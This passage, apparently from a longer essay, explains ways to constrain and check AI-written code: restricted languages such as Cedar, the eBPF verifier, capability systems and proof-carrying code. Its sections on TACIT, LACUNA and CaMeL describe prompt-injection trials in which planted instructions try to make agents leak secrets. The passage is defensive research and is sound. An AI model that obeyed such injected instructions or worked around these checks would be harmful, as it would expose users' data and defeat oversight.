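The employer might also ask whether a program's output has an upper limit. A large output doesn't rule out a higher limit, and small outputs, however many, don't show that a limit exists. Matos shows that for programs with bounded loops, this question belongs to a harder class than the question about a second output value, and neither a yes nor a no has a witness that a tool could always find by searching.

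Meyer and Ritchie found that equivalence is already undecidable when loops are nested only two deep, which is no deeper than the expense program's loops over files and rows. Two nested loops are enough to multiply:

```python
product = 0
for i in range(x):
    for j in range(y):
        product = product + 1
```

Several multiplications in a row can evaluate a polynomial without any deeper nesting. A program can then return 1 if its inputs solve a given polynomial equation and 0 if they don't. Such a program is equivalent to "return 0" exactly when the equation has no solution, and Matiyasevich's theorem implies that no tool can always determine whether a solution exists. Meyer and Ritchie published three years before that theorem and needed a different proof. In 1970 Dionysios Tsichritzis showed that equivalence is decidable in Meyer and Ritchie's language if no loop is inside another. This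 result depends on the language having no built-in multiplication.

Hoyrup's theorem describes everything a tool can establish about programs in a language where every program finishes, provided a computer can list those programs one after another. The theorem also covers languages where every program finishes quickly. Suppose a tool can read a program's text and confirm some property of its outputs whenever the program has that property. Then a second tool, given an upper limit on the program's length, could do the same without the text by running the program on enough inputs.

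The second tool lists every program up to that length, crosses off those whose outputs differ from the ones it observes, and tries to confirm the property for the rest. Once it has crossed off or confirmed every program on the list, the program in question must have the property. So for questions about outputs, the text of a program that always finishes gives a general checker nothing beyond what it could get from test results and a length limit.

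There are only finitely many programs of up to 1,000 characters, so some number of tests would expose every one that ever returns a second value. But no method can calculate a sufficient number for every length, because running that many tests would then decide whether any given program ever returns a second value, and that question is undecidable.

Adding open-ended loops makes the language general-purpose. Programmers need these loops for searches with no known end and for running arbitrary programs written in the same language. The expense program needs to do neither, so the employer loses almost nothing by forbidding open-ended loops and gains an answer to question 3.

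### Decidable questions that take too long

A method that always finishes may still take longer than anyone can wait. For example, a solver could eventually find the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to a particular 617-digit number, because the question has no loops and involves only numbers of limited size. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on nobody being able to do this in a reasonable time.

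Even finite automata can become unwieldy. A short pattern can describe all texts whose twentieth character from the end is an "a", but an automaton that reads the text once from left to right needs 1,048,576 states to recognise them, because its states must record which of the last twenty characters were "a". A tool that compares patterns by converting them to automata will be slow on patterns like this one.

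Teams that use solvers therefore set a time limit. A reviewer should treat a timeout as a rejection, which keeps the check sound but causes more needless rejections. How often these occur depends on the language and the programs people write in it, so measurements from working systems are more informative than the worst case.

### Cedar

Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Amazon Web Services developed it, uses it in its own products and released it as open source. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the language's designers chose its features so that a solver can answer questions about every policy. Cedar has no general loops, and its policies can't change anything. It denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. Numbers have 64 bits, and a policy can multiply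 only by a constant.

In Cedar, the employer's rule for approving claims might read:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when   { resource.cents < 50000 }
unless { resource.submitter == principal };
```

Anyone may approve a claim below 500.00, except one they submitted themselves. Suppose the assistant then adds a condition to the last line:

```
unless { resource.submitter == principal && resource.cents > 20000 };
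```

The extra condition narrows the exception, so people may now approve their own claims up to 200.00, even though the edit looks stricter. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (2026) describes the same mistake in a shop's discount rule, where the new policy would allow an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked. AWS's analysis tool labels the edited policy "more permissive".

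To compare two policies, the tool translates both into formulas and uses a solver to search for a request that one policy allows and the other denies. Cutler and colleagues proved that this translation is sound and complete. If the solver finds no such request, none exists, and any request it finds is a real difference. None of the tools for general-purpose languages can guarantee both. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) reports that the proof has since been carried out in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

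The analysis is also fast. Cutler and colleagues rewrote the policies of three example applications, modelled on a document store, a code-hosting site and a to-do list, and used the tool to check whether the rewrites were equivalent to the originals. Translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average. Median times ranged from about 45 to 120 milliseconds for correct rewrites and from about 55 to 134 milliseconds for rewrites with a deliberate error. The applications were small, so these times don't show how fast the tool would be with thousands of policies.

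Even in a language this limited, giving the solver one rule carelessly could have made the questions undecidable. Cedar puts users and teams into groups, and a group can't be a member of itself, directly or through other groups. Stating this rule for every possible group, the obvious approach, would have made the solver time out or fail to answer. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any one policy refers to only a few groups, so their tool states the rule for those alone.

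They compare their language with Rego to explain why they gave up some expressiveness. Rego lets policy authors define their own ways of combining rules and searching data, but it is based on Datalog, a query language for which equivalence is undecidable, even though every plain Datalog query finishes.

Cedar can't total expenses, but it can decide whether Ana may approve a claim, provided the application calls it before acting and supplies correct data about the claim. Comparing a new policy's permissiveness with the old one's also assumes that the old policy was right. The reviewer has to trust the software that evaluates the policies, too. Cutler and colleagues tested that software by running the real program and a Lean model of it on the same random inputs, and this kind of testing had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

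### The eBPF verifier

Linux lets programs add small extensions to its *kernel*, the central part of the operating system, while the machine is running. Companies use these extensions, called *eBPF* programs, to monitor systems and filter network traffic. A mistake in the kernel can crash the machine or expose its memory, so the kernel runs a checker, the eBPF verifier, before loading an extension. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and terminates on all inputs.

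The verifier simulates the program with ranges of values, so it can raise the same false alarms as interval analysis and reject a safe program. It also rejects any program, safe or not, if the simulation exceeds a million instructions.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of well-known eBPF projects had made to get programs past the verifier. In all 72 cases, the original program was safe. In 27 of them, the developers had split a large program into smaller ones because it exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of one program, BMC, had to split it into seven parts. Many programs pass only if the compiler optimises them into a form the verifier accepts. Because the study selected only changes made to get past the verifier, it doesn't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs.

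The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul used an error in how the verifier tracked ranges of 32-bit values to take full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account. *Heimdall* (2026) reports nine bugs in programs the verifier had accepted, including one that leaked kernel memory to ordinary programs. The programs' developers have fixed eight of them. A bug in an accepted program isn't always due to a verifier error, because the verifier doesn't check whether a program does what its author intended.

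*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) suggests that errors are likely to continue because the verifier is large and its developers change it in every kernel release to allow more kinds of programs. A logical error in the verifier can let an unsafe program through. Attempts to make it reject fewer safe programs add code that must also be trusted. One such project sends the hard cases to a solver outside the kernel and uses a small checker inside the kernel to confirm the solver's proofs. *Keel* reports 13 bugs in that checker, some of which could have let unsafe programs in.

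Even when the verifier's verdict is correct, compilation can invalidate it. The verifier approves *bytecode*, an intermediate form of the program, which a compiler in the kernel then turns into machine code. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that this compiler has to preserve the behaviour that the verifier approved.

Cedar's designers kept the language small enough for exact answers, while eBPF's developers kept extending what programmers may write and accepted an approximate checker that is hard to keep correct. The checker's acceptance of an eBPF program is good evidence that the program will not loop forever or crash in certain ways, but it is almost no evidence about whether the program's results are right.

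### Safety controllers in industry

For more than twenty years, chemical plants and refineries have based how much they check a program partly on the language it is written in. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, distinguishes three kinds of language. In a *fixed program language*, an engineer can only set values, such as the pressure that triggers an alarm. In a *limited variability language*, the engineer connects ready-made blocks into a diagram, for example to close a valve when two of three sensors report high pressure. A *full variability language* is a general-purpose language such as C.

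The standard's requirements for application programs cover the first two kinds. Anyone who writes the safety logic in a full variability language has to follow the software part of a broader standard, IEC 61508, which sets out design, coding and testing methods according to the level of risk.

The categories don't match the mathematical hierarchy exactly, because many of the ready-made blocks are timers or counters, which remember earlier readings, and the controller reruns the whole diagram many times a second. The standard relies on engineers having fewer ways to go wrong when they can only connect tested blocks, and on plant staff who aren't programmers being able to read the result. It doesn't claim that a tool can answer every question about a diagram. An employer could adopt the same arrangement for AI-written code by approving settings after a quick look, sending loop-free rules to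 a solver, and reserving slow human reading for general programs.

### What a weaker language costs

Programs may become longer. Without loops, adding up a thousand claims takes 999 written additions. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some functions the difference has no practical limit. The idea behind a simple version of his result is short:

1. Take any language in which every program finishes, and list all of its programs of up to a million characters.
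2. In a general-purpose language, write a program that takes a number *n*, runs the *n*th program on the list with input *n*, and returns that program's output plus one. If the list has no *n*th program, it returns 0.
3. The new program differs from every program on the list on at least one input, so nothing on the list computes the same function.
4. The weaker language can still express the function if it can write out a table of values, because only finitely many outputs differ from 0. But that program must be longer than a million characters.

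The program in step 2 needs little more than an interpreter for the weaker language. Replacing a million with a hundred-digit number adds only about a hundred characters to the program, but makes the shortest version in the weaker language too long for any computer to store.

Functions like this are artificial, and Blum's theorem doesn't imply that an expense-report program will become unmanageably long. It does show that extra reading can cancel the benefit of easier checking. A reviewer who has to read a restricted version ten times as long as the original may be worse off, unless a tool can answer the questions that matter.

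Languages can also be more powerful than people expect. Python's regular expressions can describe sets of strings that no finite automaton can recognise, because a pattern can refer back to text it has already matched. For instance, `(.+)\1` matches a piece of text followed by an exact copy of itself. Dominik Freydenberger proved in 2013 that no algorithm can always decide whether two patterns with this feature match the same strings. Loading a file in Python's `pickle` format can run code, although the format looks like a way to store plain data.

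Spreadsheet programs are an example closer to the clerk's work, because they can treat a claimant's name in `report.csv` as a formula. A reviewer who approved the report as plain data would have missed that the accounts department could be opening a file containing formulas. In 2021 Microsoft's researchers announced that a new function, LAMBDA, had made Excel's formula language capable of any computation. Before relying on a restriction, the reviewer should therefore check which features the software accepts, including any added in later versions.

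### How well models write restricted languages

Lost convenience matters less when an AI system does the rewriting, provided it can write the restricted language. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can write Cedar. They compiled 200 correct policies from structured specifications, had a language model describe each one in ordinary English, and then asked GPT-6-Luna to write the policy from the description. A solver showed that GPT-6-Luna's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the original in 132 cases, or 66%.

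In their alternative method, the model first breaks the requirements into small statements, and a person or another model approves each one. The system uses the approved statements to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. The model then writes a policy, and the solver checks it against these limits. If the policy fails, the model receives feedback on whether the policy was too strict or too loose, usually with a specific request as an example. This raised the number of correct policies to 178, or 89%.

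The feedback helps even when the model doesn't have to interpret the requirements. On 100 tasks where the limits were given, GPT-5.5 met every limit in 85 tasks when it had one attempt and saw only the description and the vocabulary. It succeeded in 94 when it could read the checker's ordinary error messages and try again, and in all 100 with the more specific feedback. An average run needed 2.2 attempts and cost about six cents, while a developer who had to learn Cedar first would take far longer.

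The eBPF verifier is harder for models to satisfy. Its error message marks where it stopped, which can be far from the line that caused the problem. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gave a model one attempt to repair each of 75 rejected programs. The model repaired 22, and 38 when a separate tool had located the problem. The result doesn't show how many it could have repaired with more attempts.

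Both results fit the idea that a restricted language is most useful to an AI author when its checker can report the reason for a rejection, but they also show where mistakes remain. Vatsa and colleagues requested 200 policies with their method. All 197 that were completed passed the solver's checks, but 19 of them were wrong because the limits calculated from the approved statements were wrong. In 17 of those cases, the limits required the policy to allow requests that the correct policy denied.

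## Limiting what a program can reach

A program that always finishes can still do a great deal of damage. This function has a single loop over a finite list, so the answer to question 3 is yes:

```python
def tidy(folder):
    for path in list(folder.iterdir()):
        path.unlink()    # deletes the file
```

If someone runs it on the claims folder, it deletes every claim.

A program that can use unlimited loops and memory but has no reference to anything outside itself, such as a file, a network connection or another program, can still run any algorithm. By Rice's theorem, no tool can always determine what it will return, but the program can only return a value, use up time and memory, or run forever. Computing power is therefore separate from authority, and questions 1 and 2 are about authority. An employer who limits authority can answer both without giving up a general-purpose language.

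### The object-capability rules

In an *object-capability language*, references to objects are the only source of authority. An object combines data with the functions, called *methods*, that work on that data. Files and network connections are objects too, so code that holds a reference to a file object can use the file, and code without one can't. This depends on three rules:

1. There is no ambient authority. Code can't open a file or a connection merely by knowing its name.
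2. Nobody can forge a reference. Code can't guess or calculate one, and it can't get at an object's private data except through the object's methods.
3. There is no global state that code can change. Otherwise two parts of a program could affect each other without a reference between them.

Python breaks all three rules, and the third is the easiest to overlook. Its `decimal` module has a setting for how many digits to use in calculations, which all code in the same thread normally shares. If another component lowers that setting to two digits, the expense program will report Ana's 35.50 as 36.00, even though the other component never had a reference to her total.

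*Robust Composition* (Miller 2006) lists the ways an object can get a reference to another object under these rules. It may have the reference from the start, create the other object, be given the reference by its own creator, or be introduced to the other object by a third that already holds references to both. If no chain of references connects two objects, neither can do anything to create one. A reviewer can therefore follow references to bound what a piece of code might reach.

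### Permission, authority and behaviour

Miller also distinguishes what a program may use directly from what it can bring about. Suppose the expense program has no reference to the payroll file but does have one to an object called `corrections`, whose only method adds a line to that file. The program has *permission* to use `corrections` but not the payroll file. Its *authority* includes adding lines to the payroll file through `corrections`, but not erasing the file. Whether the program ever adds a line depends on its *behaviour*.

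A list of who may open which file records only permissions. Here it would correctly show that the expense program can't open the payroll file, but a reviewer who relied only on the list would draw the wrong conclusion.

Working out a program's exact authority can require knowing how all the code it interacts with behaves, so Rice's theorem applies here too. But a reviewer only needs an upper limit. The crudest method is to draw all the references as a graph and assume that every object does the worst it can with the references it holds. Under that assumption, the expense program might erase payroll, since `corrections` holds a full reference to the file. A reviewer can get a tighter limit by reading the few lines of `corrections` and counting only what they do, while still assuming the worst about the expense program.

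*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of limits on what a program can reach. It distinguishes between limits based on the graph alone and limits that take behaviour into account. It also distinguishes between current and eventual limits, which matters because a program may receive more references while it runs.

With this method, the reviewer reads the small trusted objects around the AI-written code and makes no claim about what that code does. The limit then holds for any program that replaces the AI-written code.

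### The expense program with two capabilities

The assistant can rewrite the expense program so that it receives a folder it can only read and a report it can only write:

```python
def total_expenses(claims: ReadableFolder, report: WritableReport) -> None:
    totals = {}
    for row in claims.rows():
        employee = row["employee"].strip()
        totals[employee] = totals.get(employee, Decimal(0)) + Decimal(row["amount"])
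    report.write_row("employee", "amount")
    for employee, amount in sorted(totals.items()):
        report.write_row(employee, f"{amount:.2f}")
```

People write and review the two classes, along with a short launcher that creates the objects and passes them in:

```python
class ReadableFolder:
    def __init__(self, path):
        self._path = path

    def rows(self):
        for file in sorted(self._path.glob("*.csv")):
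            with file.open(newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
                yield from csv.DictReader(f)

class WritableReport:
    def __init__(self, file):
        self._writer = csv.writer(file)

    def write_row(self, employee, amount):
        self._writer.writerow([employee, amount])

folder, report_name = sys.argv[1:]
with open(report_name, "x", newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    total_expenses(ReadableFolder(Path(folder)), WritableReport(f))
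```

Suppose for now that the language enforces the three rules. Then the program cannot send data off the machine (Question 1), because neither object has a method for doing so. The report could still leave the machine if the clerk chooses a shared network drive for it, unless the employer sets the launcher to block such locations.

The answer to question 2, whether the program can change any file but the report, is also no. `ReadableFolder` only reads, and `WritableReport` holds a single open file. The mode `"x"` makes Python create a new file, or stop if the name is already in use, even as a link to another file, so the report can't be the payroll file.

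A reviewer can answer both questions by reading the first line of `total_expenses` and the fifteen lines of classes and launcher. The answers would stay the same if the assistant replaced the rest of the function with ten thousand lines that nobody could follow. Questions 3 and 4 remain open, because the function could loop forever or report zero for everyone. Even the doubling can return if the clerk saves each report in the claims folder under a new name ending in `.csv`, because the next run will count the old totals as claims.

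In ordinary Python, however, the first line guarantees nothing, because the function could import the standard library's file and network tools. The Pvote reviewers worked with a subset of Python for similar reasons. The employer needs something to enforce the rules, either around the program or in its language.

WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs that browsers and many servers can run, enforces a limit around the program. Its instructions can calculate and use memory that the host system provides, but they can't open files or connections. For anything like that, a program has to call functions it imports from the host, and every compiled module lists its imports and their types. If the expense program imported only one function for reading the next claim and another for writing a row, a reviewer could answer questions 1 and 2 from the list and the host's two functions.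 This works for any language that compiles to WebAssembly. But the limit applies to the whole module, so a library compiled into it could also use both functions.

### Joe-E

*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) describes a subset of Java that enforces the rules inside the language and was designed partly to make security reviews easier. Every Joe-E program is also an ordinary Java program, and a checker called the *verifier* reports any use of a forbidden feature.

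| What Joe-E forbids | What the feature would allow |
|---|---|
| Methods written in another language | Almost anything, including forged references |
| Reflection that ignores the label `private` | Reading an object's private data from outside |
| Global variables that can change | Affecting other code without a reference to it |
| Library functions that open files by name | Opening any file on the machine |
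| Custom code that runs when Java discards an object | Getting hold of an object that failed its own safety checks |
| Exceptions that contain changeable objects | Leaking a capability through an error report |
| Continuing after an error such as running out of memory | Using objects that the error left half-updated |

Exceptions can leak capabilities indirectly. Suppose Bob's code holds a secret capability and lends it to Chuck's code for one task. Chuck's code fails and throws an exception containing the capability. Bob's code doesn't handle the exception, so Java passes it on to Alice's code, which had called Bob's, and Alice now has the capability. A reviewer who read only Bob's code would not anticipate this leak. Joe-E prevents it by requiring that exceptions contain only data that nobody can change.

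With these features gone, a reviewer can treat a method's signature as its security policy. A method can use only its arguments, the object it belongs to, and whatever it can reach or create from those. Mettler and colleagues give the example of a downloaded image-decoding plug-in that takes an array of bytes and returns a bitmap. Its type prevents it from storing anything that can change. The worst a malicious plug-in can do to the data is return the wrong picture. It can't send the image anywhere, or keep one image and reveal it while decoding the next.

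A reviewer can also check some properties by reading a single class. One example in the paper is a log with a private text buffer and one public method, which adds an entry. In Joe-E, reading that class is enough to show that no other code can delete an entry. In full Java, the reviewer would have to read the whole program to check that no code uses reflection to reach the buffer.

Calls to other objects need more care. When a method calls an argument's `write` method, a subclass may have replaced `write` with different code, so the reviewer has to know where the object came from or that nobody can extend its class.

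Mettler and colleagues converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines to Joe-E, so that parsing the same page always gives the same result and has no side effects. They also wrote much of the Waterken server, which hosts web applications whose owners don't trust each other. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of unrestricted Java. In a security review of Waterken, they followed references to check which capabilities the server gave its hosted applications, and found that this let reviewers concentrate on a small part of the code at a time.

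That experience is useful, but it comes from Joe-E's own designers, who give no count of the faults found or the hours saved. They also say that most programmers would need training in capability design, and that most existing Java code would not pass the verifier. The second problem matters less for new code that an AI system writes to order. The unrestricted Java in Waterken still needs the same careful review as any other Java code.

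### The DarpaBrowser review

In 2002 David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed the DarpaBrowser, a web browser written in an earlier object-capability language called E. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored the review. One aim of the design was to keep the component that displays web pages from doing harm even if it was malicious.

Someone has to decide which methods in an existing library respect the capability rules, a job known as *taming*. Wagner and Tribble found a serious weakness in the list of library methods that E programs could use, which inadvertently allowed a number of methods that broke the rules. A mistake like this can give every program in the language authority that no signature shows.

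Taming is difficult because dangerous methods can look harmless. For example, a Java `File` object for one folder also gives access to the folders above it, because its `getParentFile` method returns the parent folder and repeated calls lead to the top of the disk. Another part of the library opens a named file inside a given folder, but if the folder is missing, Java looks for the name on the whole disk. Joe-E excludes both and supplies a safe replacement for the second.

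Mettler and colleagues cite the review as a reason for caution about their own list. They approved methods one at a time and left out any they were unsure about, but they still call taming a substantial weakness of their approach. The weakness is at least confined to the list, so when a reviewer finds a bad entry, removing it protects every program the verifier checks from then on.

### Capabilities in Scala's types

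Joe-E's types show which objects a method receives, but they don't record which capabilities a function keeps. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use an experimental feature of the language Scala 3 that does. The type of each value includes a *capture set*, which lists every capability the value might use:

```scala
val addLine = (s: String) => report.write(s)   // String ->{report} Unit
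val addTax  = (n: Int) => n + n / 10           // Int -> Int
```

The first function takes text, returns no useful value and may use `report`. The second has an empty capture set and is *pure*, so it can't write a file, send a message or cause any other tracked effect. The compiler works out these sets and rejects code that uses a capability its type doesn't allow.

Capture sets also let a programmer lend a capability for a limited time. A program can request access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler ensures that nothing leaving the block keeps that access. For example, it rejects a block that returns a function that could read the folder later.

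Pure functions make it possible to process secrets without revealing them. Odersky and colleagues put secret data into a container called `Classified`. Code can apply a function to the contents through a method called `map`, which accepts only pure functions and puts the result into another `Classified` container:

```scala
val claims = readClassified("march.csv")
val total  = claims.map(text => addUp(text))                     // accepted
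val leak   = claims.map(text => { report.write(text); text })    // rejected
```

The compiler rejects the last line because the function uses `report`. If Ben's claims are in a `Classified` container, the types establish, for every pair of runs, that nothing the program writes to Ana's line can depend on them. Odersky and colleagues turn errors, such as the one Ben's `twelve` caused in the original program, into ordinary failure values, which can stay inside the container.

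All of this would be useless if code could avoid the type checks, so the compiler has a *safe mode* for code from an untrusted author. Safe mode forbids reflection, unchecked conversions between types, and annotations that switch off warnings. It also allows only library components that obey the same rules or that a programmer has marked as safe. The compiler does not verify these marks, so each marked component adds to the trusted base, much like an entry on E's list.

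TACIT, the system built around this, lets an AI agent act by writing Scala code. A server compiles the code in safe mode and runs it only if it compiles. The agent can have a trusted local model summarise a secret document inside the container. When the agent prints the result, the user sees the summary, but the agent sees only a row of asterisks.

### What the trials measured

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 *prompt injections*, which are instructions meant to change an agent's behavior, planted in data it reads. They also gave the agent 11 direct or deceptive requests for the secrets. Each of two models went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with the secrets as plain text.

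| Trials in which no secret appeared in the output | With the types | Without the types |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 (100%) | 129 of 131 (98.5%) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 (100%) | 120 of 131 (91.6%) |

The samples are small, and the 120 injection trials reuse the same few tasks and attacks. If the types had made no difference for Claude, both of its leaks would have fallen in the half without the types about one time in four. MiniMax leaked eleven times without the types and never with them, which is very unlikely to be chance. A system that leaked in 2% of such cases would still have about a 7% chance of no leaks in 131 independent trials.

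The main support for TACIT is therefore the argument about types, which covers every program the compiler accepts. The trials test whether the implementation works as intended. The core of the type system has computer-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no proof that safe mode delivers everything they claim for it.

They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests with tasks in banking, office work, team chat and travel. Across two models and more than 1,900 trials, one injection succeeded. In that trial, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the reviews contained a planted recommendation for a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation, which the test counted as a successful attack. The types worked as designed, because hotel reviews are public and the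 agent was allowed to show them to the user.

Writing typed code did not greatly reduce the agents' success at ordinary tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of about five problems. At most 8% of the code that models wrote for τ²-bench needed another attempt before it compiled.

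### LACUNA and CaMeL

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, go further in letting a model write parts of a running program. The work comes from the same research group as TACIT. A developer leaves a gap in the program and describes what belongs there:

```scala
def totalExpenses(claims: ReadableFolder^, report: WritableReport^): Unit =
  agent("total the claims per employee and write the report")
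```

When the program reaches the gap, a model writes the missing code, and the compiler checks it as if the developer had typed it there. The code can use only what is in scope at that point, so the scope serves as its set of permissions. If any line fails the check, none of the code runs. Nobody reads the code before it runs, so people review only the surrounding program. Without safe mode, the code could get around the limits by using reflection or by running commands that start other programs.

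CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, enforces its limits while the program runs. One model plans the task and another extracts data from untrusted text. An interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and can stop an action that would send a value to the wrong place. A check at run time can use the actual value, such as the address on an email, whereas a compiler's check has to hold for every possible value. But the interpreter may stop the program partway through its work, and a reviewer can rely on the limits only where the code runs in that interpreter.

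Odersky and colleagues see two further drawbacks in CaMeL. Its subset of Python doesn't let the model define functions, and it loses the record of where a value came from once the value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. CaMeL competes with their own system, but both criticisms concern CaMeL's design and don't depend on their measurements.

All three systems have results on AgentDojo for the same two models, with about 950 injection trials per model:

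| | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Successful injections, o4-mini-high | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banking tasks completed, o4-mini-high | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| Office tasks completed, o4-mini-high | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| Chat tasks completed, o4-mini-high | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| Travel tasks completed, o4-mini-high | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |

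Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task success as comparable to CaMeL's. That is generous for office and chat tasks with o4-mini-high, where TACIT is more than 20 points behind. The gaps are smaller with Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in travel, where TACIT completed 64.3% of tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the types don't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse something it needs for its task, and they consider LACUNA's successful injections consistent with this. A developer who puts more in scope than the task needs makes such misuse easier.

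LACUNA also did worse than ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, about 55 fewer than tool calls, which solved 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", but the difference is large enough to matter in customer service. The types may not be the cause, because LACUNA also requires the model to organise the whole conversation in code. Much depends on how well the model writes Scala. The compiler rejected 3.2% of what the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for retail tasks, and 89% of what it wrote for telecom tasks.

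### What limited authority still allows

A program can misuse the authority it needs. The expense program has to write the report, so it can write false totals or copy one employee's claims into another's line. It can also write spreadsheet formulas unless the employer has `write_row` reject them, and those formulas may do things that the program itself can't. Restrictions like this can't guarantee that the totals are correct. That guarantee requires a specification and a proof that the program meets it.

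Capture sets track effects such as writing to a file, but not time. Suppose a pure function runs for a second if Ben's claims exceed 1,000.00 and finishes at once if they don't. Anyone who can time the program can then tell whether the claims exceed that amount, even though the result stays in its container. Odersky and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee. Joe-E doesn't limit a program's use of time or memory either, so a program in either system could bring the machine to a standstill.

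Letting a program start other programs can undo most of the protection. The compiler checks the Scala code that starts the other program, but not the other program itself. If the expense program could start a command-line tool that copies files over a network, the answer to question 1 would be yes. TACIT lets the user list the commands an agent may start, and Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping that list short and running the commands in a sandbox.

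The guarantees also depend on everything in the trusted base. For TACIT this includes the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, a shared library of about 1,000 lines, and the local model that handles secrets. A sandbox gives some protection if one of these fails. It can't replace the types, because a sandbox that allows a program to read a secret file and contact an outside service does not stop it from sending the file's contents to that service.

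### Reading the interface

The reviewer now has to check the objects the program receives, where a small mistake can undo the whole arrangement. *The Need for Capability Policies* (Drossopoulou and Noble, 2013) illustrates this with a short electronic money program adapted from the Joe-E paper. Users keep money in purses, and only someone who holds the mint can create more. Each purse has a private reference to its mint. If a programmer adds a method called `getMint` that returns this reference, anyone with a purse can create money. The change looks like an ordinary convenience, and it would pass Joe-E's verifier, which cannot determine that the mint was supposed to stay private.

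Drossopoulou and Noble trace the problem to policies that nobody writes down in one place. The rule that only the mint can create money depends on a check in one method, several `private` and `final` labels, and the way two constructors set their values. They argue that programmers should state such rules explicitly, so that someone can check the code against them.

For the expense program, the employer could write: "The program may read the claims in this folder and write rows to this report, and nothing else." The reviewer then checks what each method the program can call does and what it returns. If a method returns another object, the reviewer checks that object's methods too, continuing until there are no new ones. A method on `ReadableFolder` that returned its `Path` object would fail this check, because a program can use a `Path` to reach the rest of the disk and delete files.

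The fifteen lines shown earlier contain a subtler mistake. `rows` opens anything whose name ends in `.csv`, including links. If someone has put a link to the payroll file in the claims folder, the program can read payroll and copy it into the report. This breaks the employer's written rule, although it doesn't change the answers to questions 1 and 2. Making `rows` skip links fixes the mistake. At the Pvote review's pace, reading those fifteen lines would take three hours. The employer has to repeat that reading only when the classes or the launcher change, however often the assistant rewrites the program.

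## Requiring a proof with the program

Limits on what a program can reach do not answer question 4, so the employer also needs a proof that the program meets its specification. Such a proof may be hard to find, but a tool can check it mechanically by confirming that each step follows from an accepted rule. The employer can therefore have the assistant find the proof and reject any program that arrives without a valid one. If the checker works correctly, the employer does not have to trust the assistant to be careful or honest, because nobody can produce a valid proof of a false claim.

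### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code began as an answer to the problem that the eBPF verifier handles in Linux, whether to run a stranger's code inside the kernel. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the kernel publish a *safety policy* and that each program carry a proof that it obeys the policy. A year later Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), set out the procedure in detail:

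1. The *consumer*, who will run the program, publishes the policy. It lists the permitted operations, the conditions for each, and what must hold when the program starts and ends.
2. The *producer* writes the program and uses a tool to turn it and the policy into one logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
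4. The consumer computes the formula again from the program that arrived, and checks the proof against it.
5. If the proof is valid, the consumer can run the program any number of times without further checks.

Recomputing the formula protects the consumer against tampering. If somebody alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the proof still works, the altered program also obeys the policy. A cryptographic signature gives a weaker guarantee because it only identifies the author, who may have made a mistake.

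Necula's proof rules are so simple that a basic checker takes only a couple of pages of code. But the consumer must also trust the tool that computes the formula, which can be much larger. In one later commercial system, this tool had 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in it could have led the consumer to check a proof of the wrong formula.

One of Necula's examples, a hand-written machine-code function that adds up the numbers in a list, resembles the expense program. The proof showed that the function read only memory it was allowed to read and that, if it finished, it returned an integer. A function that always returned zero could also have passed, because the policy did not require the result to be the sum.

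Necula doubted that this kind of proof search would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would one day produce proofs of simple properties automatically. Proofs of full correctness still took a great deal of work. The original proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took some 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line, compared with twelve minutes per line for the Pvote reviewers.

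### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Much of the current work on proofs by AI models uses three systems. Dafny is a programming language designed for verification. For each function, the author states what must be true when it starts (the *precondition*) and what must be true when it ends (the *postcondition*), and a solver tries to prove that the code meets them. Dafny can then translate the program into Python or Java. Verus works similarly for a subset of Rust, a language that many companies already use.

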